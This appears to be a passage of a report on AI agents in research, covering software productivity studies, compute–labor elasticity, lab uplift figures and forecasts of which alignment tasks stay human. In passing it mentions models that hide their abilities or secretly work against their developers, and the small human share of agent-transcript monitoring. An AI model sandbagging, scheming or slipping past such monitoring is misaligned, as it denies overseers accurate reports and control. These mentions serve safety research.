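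AI can also create a need for colleagues. Many biologists struggled to run AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, without help from computer scientists. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 692 lead researchers who published work using AlphaFold with 2,822 who didn't. The share of collaborators who were computer scientists rose by 0.48 percentage points more among adopters than among non-adopters. Adopters had about ten collaborators each, so this amounts to one additional computer scientist for every 20 lead researchers. Adoption had no measurable effect on collaboration with other fields. The small effect on collaboration with computer scientists shrank between 2022 and 2024, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to easier versions of the tool.

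The 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* shouldn't count as evidence, because MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The paper claimed that an AI tool helped scientists at a large company discover 44 percent more materials, which would be some of the most direct evidence on this subject if it were sound.

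### From code to finished software

Bottleneck models predict that speeding up one task will raise final output by much less. Software is a good test of this because developers leave a record at every stage, from lines of code to finished releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared the pair's output 21 to 30 weeks later.

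| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Added together, the effects of autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unsupervised were increases of 180 percent in commits, 50 percent in the number of projects a developer worked on, and 30 percent in releases.

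To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which makes them strong complements. Under the equal-weights formula used earlier, a tenfold increase in code with the same human effort would raise output by only 26 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would add almost nothing more. After the tenfold increase, an extra hour of human effort would add about two and a half times as much output as before.

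This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring σ between research tasks, although it was measured between stages of software production. If the same value held in the 100-hour project, the ceiling on output per researcher would be about 8.5, far below the 62 implied by Tadepalli's baseline.

The true elasticity may be higher. A count of releases does not measure how much each one contains, so a developer who ships an update every month and doubles its contents appears to have gained nothing. Agents may also write longer code for the same job, which would exaggerate the gains at the first stage. People who adopt a tool may have been about to do more work anyway. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that its adopters made 23 percent more commits in the long run. That is much less than the 109 percent for interactive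 agents, but about as large as the effect of those agents on releases.

Released software also has to find users. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have had time to discover them. Similarly, a safety research finding reduces risk only if a developer acts on it.

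### What happened to the reviewers

According to Demirer and colleagues, people are the bottleneck at the later stages. A company can respond by hiring more people for those stages, accepting less careful work, or automating those stages too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that did all three to some extent.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. He and colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers completed an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

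How much of this came from AI is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output 1.46-fold at April 2026 levels of AI use. Only about 12 percent came immediately, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

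The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

The headline figure greatly understates how much review changed. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented on 21 percent of pull requests, down from 39 percent.

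These percentages don't show that AI also created work for human reviewers. There were so many more pull requests that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. But the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold, so AI was a complement to human reviewers by the first measure and a substitute by the second.

The shift in review doesn't appear to have caused more obvious mistakes at the company. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these tests are weak because an unnoticed error leads to neither a reversal nor a fix. The same shift would be much riskier in a safety team, where an unnoticed scoring error can invalidate a whole study.

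Employment doesn't seem to have fallen either. If total output rose 3.1-fold and output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, the number of people contributing code must have risen by about half. Some of the additional contributors may have been new hires and others managers who had gone back to coding, so this isn't clear evidence of a Jevons effect. But it shows that a company can double output per developer without cutting the number of people who write code.

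This was a favorable case, because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. This fits the idea that AI helps more with new experiment code than it did with the mature projects in the METR trial.

The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grew. He and colleagues found that output rose with a developer's accumulated use of AI, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models being released. Demirer and colleagues followed people who had adopted Claude Code at launch, and saw their output level off and then jump when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, so better models seem a more likely cause than practice in that group. The cause matters for hiring because a researcher who has spent a year directing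 agents is hard to replace if the gains come from practice, whereas a newcomer can catch up quickly if they come from the models.

### Researchers and computing power

AI research needs chips for experiments as well as people, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labor and computing power replace each other. Their σ therefore measures whether more thinking, by people or machines, can make up for fewer experiments, not the elasticity between human and AI labor.

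They used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations of one company in one year. They estimate σ from how much more computing power per researcher companies bought as it became cheaper relative to wages. If K is research computing power, H the number of staff, w the wage and r the price of computing power, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

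so σ is the slope of a line through the data. This first version gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labor and computing power are good substitutes.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. As those models grow, each useful experiment needs more computing power, so a company can own far more chips and still run no more experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, which adds a term for the size of training runs:

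ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(training computing power)

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

The same history leads to different conclusions in the two versions. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that they were substituting it for labor. But the cost of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that they needed both computing power and labor.

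The next table shows what each answer implies for a researcher. The calculation is original and uses invented starting values of 10 units of labor and 10 of experimental capacity, weighted equally. Capacity means computing power in the first column and near-frontier experiments in the second. In the calculation, as in Whitfill and Wu's model, AI labor can do everything a researcher can.

| | σ = 2.58 | σ = 0 |
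|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Output with ten times the labor | 46 | 10 |
| Marginal product of a researcher with ten times the labor | 0.37 (from 0.50) | 0 |
| Marginal product of a researcher with ten times the capacity | 0.90 (from 0.50) | 1 |

If AI multiplies a team's labor by ten and the team gets no more chips, an additional researcher becomes less valuable under both estimates of σ. The loss is modest when σ is 2.58, because the team can still put the extra labor into finding better ways to use the same chips. When σ is 0, an additional researcher adds nothing, because researchers and chips are complements and AI labor has made chips the scarce input. A funder who believed the estimate of 0 would pay for computing power before hiring anyone.

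Whitfill and Wu can't tell which version is right, mainly because they don't know how much computing power the laboratories used for research. They had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of its two inputs. Computing power also appears on both sides of the second equation in a fixed ratio, so the estimate in effect depends on how headcount changed with prices.

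The other data are rough too. Headcounts include sales and operations staff, many wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the mix of chips each company used is partly a guess. Prices and hiring may also have influenced each other. Adding the size of training runs completely changed the estimate of σ, which is evidence against the first version, because the estimate shouldn't have changed if that version were correct. However, the first version relies less on the assumed ratio.

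The right value probably differs between kinds of safety research. Testing whether a frontier model hides its abilities requires large experiments and is closer to the second version. Much other work uses small models, as in the project where agents looked for ways to fix known alignment failures, and careful design can save a lot of computing power. The estimates stop in 2024, before agents could do much of the labor, so they cover substitution between chips and human labor, not between chips and AI labor.

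### Young workers in exposed jobs

None of these studies shows whether employers hire fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines this using payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no sign that AI has reduced employment across the economy, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

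The 19 percent is relative to employment in the less exposed jobs. If employment had grown by 10 percent in those jobs, it would have fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed ones. The gap has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of the study in August 2025.

Critics have proposed other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Companies that had expanded while borrowing was cheap may have stopped hiring when it became expensive, and a hiring freeze mostly affects young workers. Lambert and Schindler's explanation, remote work, is harder to rule out because it also predicts harm to beginners but not to experienced workers, in largely the same jobs.

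The timing of the decline gives some support to both the AI and remote work explanations. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in late November 2022, so AI can hardly have caused the start of the decline. But remote work spread mainly in 2020 and 2021, and it doesn't obviously explain why the gap was still widening in 2026, as AI agents became much better. A reasonable guess is that something else started the decline and AI has since added to it, but payroll records alone can't establish this. Data on when each employer adopted AI and when it allowed remote work would help separate their effects.

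Payroll data are also a poor guide to research assistants, whose jobs depend more on grants and professors than on sales. In the PLOS ONE papers, the average time since a co-author's first publication fell from 19.1 years in 2018–2019 to 17.6 years in 2024–2025. It should have risen if teams had begun to leave out junior researchers. That is mildly reassuring, but the average covers all fields and countries, and it misses assistants who never become authors. A better test for AI safety would be to follow applicants to its fellowships and junior posts and record how many find research jobs as agents take over more of the coding.

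## Laboratories' own figures and surveys of researchers

AI laboratories usually get the most capable agents first, so their experience may be the best guide to what other research teams will face, but outsiders can observe little of it. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies choose what to count, and the published gains range from 1.4-fold to twelvefold.

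### What the figures count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines in production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of that claim. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

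Anthropic's newer R&D Automation Index counts work instead of code. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent. None of the measured work reached AL5.

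The index doesn't measure how much time people save. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when the researcher stops giving detailed directions, even if checking the result then takes as long as directing the work did. If many tasks were already close to the threshold between the two categories in February, a fairly small improvement in Claude could have moved a quarter of the work across it.

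Surveys collect people's own estimates of AI's uplift. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey, published in May 2026, in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. They also cite a figure of roughly 4 from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that in a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put their gain at about 12 times in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

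These estimates require people to imagine working without AI, which gets harder the longer they have used it. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. In the randomized trial described earlier, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than 4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the October polls very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions.

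### How 90 percent of the code can mean 1.67 times the research

Coding and running the experiment took 50 hours of the 100-hour project. Suppose Claude now writes 90 percent of the code, and the researcher needs 10 hours to give instructions, review the result and write the rest. The project then takes 60 human hours. Because code now takes less of the researcher's time, the researcher also asks for more variants, checks and charts, so each project contains 4.8 times as much code as before.

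| | Before | With Claude | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 0% | 90% | |
| Human hours on coding and experiments per project | 50 | 10 | 5 times as fast |
| Projects per researcher per year | 20 | 33 | 1.67 times |
| Lines of code per researcher per year | | | 8 times |

The numbers are invented, but a laboratory in this position could truthfully announce any of these gains. A researcher answering a poll would say 5 if thinking of coding and 1.67 if thinking of finished projects. If the average project also got worse, the true gain would be even smaller.

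Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, has worked out what the eightfold rise in code implies for researchers. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can increase the amount of code. A commenter on his post gave an example in which coding originally took half the time and projects always needed the same mix of work. Even if coding then took no time, the amount of code would only double. By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven-eighths of engineers' time. It probably didn't, which suggests that engineers would previously have gone without much of the new code.

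Such code can still be useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But no one had thought it worth four years of an engineer's time, so it would be a mistake to count it as four years of research.

### What spending says about each input

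More projects per researcher don't speed up a laboratory's progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, research effort combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. AI researchers run on inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models. Research effort improves algorithms. Better algorithms, combined with computing power for training, produce more capable AI, which then contributes more to research.

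Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the exact formula for combining the three inputs. They use a standard result from economics to avoid needing one. A laboratory that minimizes its costs shifts money between inputs until the last dollar buys the same amount of research everywhere. If doubling all the inputs also doubles research effort, then

percentage rise in research effort from 1 percent more of an input = that input's share of spending

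Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on research, of which $33 million goes to salaries. An extra $1 million, spread evenly, buys 1 percent more of every input and 1 percent more research effort. One percent more staff costs $0.33 million, so it buys 0.33 percent more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The next table, calculated for this report, applies that share to the self-reported gains. It treats a gain of 4 as equivalent to having four times as many researchers.

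| Uplift per researcher | Where it comes from | Rise in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR survey, low end | 12% |
| 1.67 | Worked example | 19% |
| 2 | METR survey, high end | 26% |
| 4 | Anthropic poll, March 2026 | 59% |
| 12 | Anthropic polls, October 2026 | 129% |

The calculation assumes that labor's share stays at a third however large the uplift, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and computing power. If they are harder to substitute for each other, the larger gains shrink considerably. The one-third figure may also be out of date. Spending also reflects what laboratories believe their inputs are worth, and they may be wrong.

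### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the model to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips for training. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it would mean that laboratories could speed up without hiring anyone. It requires

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

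They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. One unit is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They use the historical relationship between the index and training compute to estimate the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. The condition then holds if one more unit of capability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

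To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which scores 16 units lower. AI's uplift for engineers was not clearly above zero then. If it has since reached the fourfold figure in the Mythos Preview system card, each unit has added about 9 percent (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold over the same 16 units would have required about a ninefold uplift.

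Even the 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and add that research output tends to rise by less than researchers' productivity because research needs more than labor. If labor's share is a third, even a true fourfold uplift would amount to about 3 percent per unit.

Another formula in the paper points to a lower figure. It multiplies inference's share of research spending by the amount that one more unit of capability adds to AI labor, which older data put at 15 to 30 percent. To get 9 percent, laboratories would have to spend 30 to 60 percent of their research budgets on running AI researchers, but Cunningham and colleagues assume this share is still low. To get 15 percent, the share would have to be at least half, leaving at most half for salaries and experiments.

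However, the gain per unit has probably been rising. Twelvefold uplift is twice what Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos 5. Taken literally, that doubling would imply a gain of more than 15 percent per unit if the new internal model were less than five units better than Mythos 5, but the polls are too weak to support that conclusion. The estimate of algorithmic progress also dates from 2024, before agents did much research. In a separate METR note, two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

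### An outside estimate for Anthropic

METR published better evidence on November 5, 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. They found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). They attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty. On these figures, scores would have risen only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

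A company whose staff reported twelvefold gains was making progress about twice as fast as before. The table of spending shares gives a similar figure for an uplift of 12, but the match could easily be a coincidence, since benchmark scores and research effort are different things. The scores cover well-specified tasks and may overstate the improvement in other abilities. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

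The result also depends on which models METR includes. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR adds unreleased models. Even specialists had expected a smaller speedup. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

This acceleration happened while human researchers were still doing much of the work. Staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that its fully autonomous contributions mattered less, although METR saw signs that these would soon matter more. AI can therefore double a laboratory's pace well before it can replace the staff.

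### What laboratories buy

Laboratories have greatly increased their use of AI labor while continuing to hire. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents simply replaced researchers, we would expect hiring to slow as laboratories used more agents, so growth in both fits complementarity.

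Rapid hiring doesn't prove that AI complements researchers, because the laboratories' budgets were also growing. Suppose a laboratory's budget for labor rises from $100 million to $300 million, and 40 percent of the new total goes to AI. Spending on salaries still rises by 80 percent, so the laboratory hires quickly even though AI has reduced its demand for people. Without AI, that spending would have tripled.

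The two sets of figures also cover different periods, and the staff counts include sales and operations. OpenAI's share can't have started above 1 percent if it grew 100-fold. A rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would hardly matter for researchers, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would change the whole organization. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital and how researchers spend their time. These measures would be much more informative than either growth rate alone.

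Anthropic has published more detail about its own staff. According to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, the company tripled in size in a year, but juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of all technical staff. If technical staff tripled along with the company, the number of juniors would still have doubled, from 21 to 42 for every 100 original technical employees. About a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said in April 2026 that they were hiring less because of AI. AI seems to have complemented juniors less than their senior colleagues, or to have substituted for some juniors while the company's rapid growth hid the effect.

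The same data suggest that human attention limits what the agents achieve. By August, agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, but they spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. Without the waits, the same agents could in principle do five times as much. The 80 percent figure is weak evidence of how much hiring another person to direct them would add, however, because an idle agent costs very little and a session that someone leaves open overnight may count as waiting.

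### Figures on safety work

Most of these numbers cover all AI research, but a few concern safety. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100 percent matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23 percent in about a week, while the agents reached 97 percent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. At $150 an hour, two people would earn $12,000 for a 40-hour week, so the agents scored about four times as high for somewhat more money. But their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the score.

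Safety work at Anthropic appears to rely on AI agents more than the company's other research does. In one sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 percent of the share used for AI-driven work. This may be only because other teams run larger training experiments.

Oversight of the agents employs few people relative to the number of transcripts it covers. Anthropic's offline monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go on to a human reviewer. If each takes a full day, ten people can handle them. Reading even 1 percent of the flagged transcripts at that pace would take 200 people, so the number of people employed depends heavily on how much the company trusts its automated reviewers.

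### What would limit researchers with unlimited help

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much labor. The company would have enough extra chips to run the copies, but computing power for experiments and training would grow only at its recent rate.

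Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already waiting for chips. The researchers guessed, with great uncertainty, that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. This would mean that 1 percent more labor adds 0.1 to 0.44 percent more progress on average, a range that includes the one-third of a percent implied by laboratories' spending.

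An additional human researcher would be worth very little in that scenario. If a 1% increase in labor always raises output by the same percentage, the value of one more researcher changes in proportion to output divided by labor. With 900 times as much labor, that value falls to about 1/45 of its original level at a speedup of 20, and to 1/450 at a speedup of 2. The scenario assumes that the copies can do everything the researcher can.

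The interviewees disagreed about whether better thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. One argued that people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much anyone could improve at it. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AI might pick more of those. The interviewees expected the largest gains in small experiments, which take longer to code than to run. But small experiments can be misleading because some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback helps GPT-3 and may do nothing for GPT-2.

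The sample was small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. They were also discussing how to make AI more capable rather than safer. Many safety projects use small models, so coding time was probably a larger share of their costs and chips will limit them later than capabilities projects. If AI labor becomes abundant, these teams might first run short of people who can judge results.

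### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Anthropic has a commercial reason to report large gains, because a company that can speed up its own research is worth more to investors. When it published its figures on code in June 2026, it was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion, as Fortune (2026) reported. It was also arguing that the world needs a way to slow or pause AI development, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that argument. Employees who own shares, or who want to be seen as skilled users of AI, may also overstate their gains in polls.

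Companies also have reasons to report a smaller speedup. A large one can trigger commitments in a company's safety policy, alarm regulators or encourage competitors. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording was defensible, because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it conveyed more certainty than the private report.

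Outside assessment only partly solves the problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That may well be true of training methods, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold how many hours researchers spend on each kind of task.

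Epoch AI proposes a standard list of AI research tasks, so that survey respondents can estimate uplift on each task instead of on their whole job. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. A safety team could ask its managers the same question about researchers and AI agents. If the managers expected 20 percent more progress from doubling either one alone and 60 percent more from doubling both, they would regard the two as complements, because another researcher would be worth more with the additional agents than without them. If they expected only 25 percent more from doubling both, they would regard the two as substitutes.

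## Practitioners' judgments of which safety tasks stay human

Some safety researchers have published forecasts of which of their tasks AI will take over, and a few have used them to advise on whom to hire and fund. These researchers mostly expect people to keep the tasks whose results are hardest to check.

### Africa's four kinds of work

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) is one of the most specific forecasts. David Demitri Africa wrote it in March 2026 for a team that both does and funds alignment research, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He argues that AI takes over a task sooner if the results are easy to check, the goal is well specified, feedback comes quickly, training data is plentiful and the task draws on few fields. These properties tend to occur together, so he sorts research into four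 kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated between September 2026 and March 2027 |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | Tasks of about a week by mid-2027, if the recent trend holds |
| Formalizing vague concerns | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps a twofold gain from AI, but no step change before September 2027 |
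| Strategic judgment | Deciding which threats the field should study | Probably the last to go |

For execution, Africa cites METR's time horizons, coding benchmarks, mathematical proofs and the laboratories' own reports. His evidence on formalization is much weaker, and he calls the quantitative part "Thin!" His main evidence is that his team hasn't found precise questions to work on in three of its five research agendas. That is good evidence that formalization is a bottleneck, but it doesn't show that people do it better than AI. For strategic judgment, his main evidence is that nobody had claimed to have automated it.

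His advice is to stop hiring or funding people mainly to carry out specified work. He thinks funders should instead pay for open-ended technical work and formalization, while his own team concentrates on formalization and strategy and builds tools for the rest. He would also hire many people with good research judgment, though he has low confidence in this. He sees AI as a substitute for researchers who implement other people's plans and a complement to those who make the plans.

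### How the forecasts have held up

Execution has gone roughly as Africa predicted. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run faster without failing correctness checks. Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. But METR found in October that Anthropic's staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, so "almost fully automated" is a more accurate description of what AI can do than of how laboratories work.

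Africa's time horizon forecast may be too cautious even on his own assumptions. If a horizon of 14.5 hours doubles every 129 days, it reaches about 39 hours after six months and 103 hours after a year. He gives these as about two days and four to five days, apparently counting 24 hours in a day. Time horizons measure working time, so 103 hours is nearly 13 eight-hour days, and the same trend would reach projects of several weeks during 2027. METR could establish only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of its tests, so whether the trend has continued is hard to check.

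AI has also improved quickly at open-ended technical work, at least where someone can score the result. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 percent in May, although another Claude judged the sessions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that agents beat experienced researchers at fixing known alignment failures. They did badly on two open research questions that had no score.

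Africa expected mathematical and theoretical work to lag behind programming by 6 to 12 months, citing a best score of 37.5 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The lag therefore looks doubtful for problems whose answers a computer can check. It may still hold for theoretical safety research, where someone must first turn a worry into a mathematical problem and could leave out the part that matters.

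*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tests one part of strategic judgment, choosing between research proposals. Safety researchers scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers were confident and gave clearly different scores. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77 percent of the time, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time. Random guessing would get 50 percent, so the model beat chance by 10 points, compared with 27 for the researchers. The model's advantage over chance is uncertain because the margin of error is about 10 points.

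This fits Africa's forecast, but it probably overstates the lead of an individual researcher. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss the proposals. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only about 53 percent of the time. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suspected that the model also had too little time and information to form a considered opinion.

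Agreement with researchers is also an imperfect measure, since a model that found a flaw they had all missed would lose points. Carrying out the proposals to see which ones produced useful results would be a better test, but it would cost far more.

### Carlsmith on what people can evaluate

Africa classifies tasks by several properties, while Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, concentrates on how people can tell good research from bad. Much of capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, only has to improve a number. In what he calls normal science, such as biology or mathematics, people check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct, and they have a good record of doing so. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, experiments and proofs settle little, so people have to rely on thinking the question through,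 and their record is much worse.

By this definition, research can require great originality without being conceptual. In a reply to a comment, Carlsmith gave the example of relativity, which was a huge conceptual breakthrough but made testable predictions. He thinks much alignment research is empirical in this sense, so people should be able to check it well enough to automate it.

Empirical research could then help automate the conceptual part. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on whether AI assistants help people judge work they couldn't judge alone, whether a model that behaves well on checkable tasks also does so on uncheckable ones, and how to detect a model that is secretly working against its developers. If these experiments succeeded, people would have better grounds for trusting AI with conceptual questions. Carlsmith is unsure how much these methods can do. He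 doubts, for instance, that they would let an average online crowd worker evaluate new research in string theory.

This plan needs good human judges at the start but makes them less necessary if it works. Carlsmith also describes a process in which AI does all the research and people intervene only when they find a problem. People would still contribute to safety, but they would no longer limit the pace of research, and one more human researcher might add little.

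One commenter objected that even normal science depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two measurements of how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both numbers, but the commenter said that one experiment rested on a wrong assumption and wasn't measuring reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that an experiment could probably test this explanation once an AI had proposed it.

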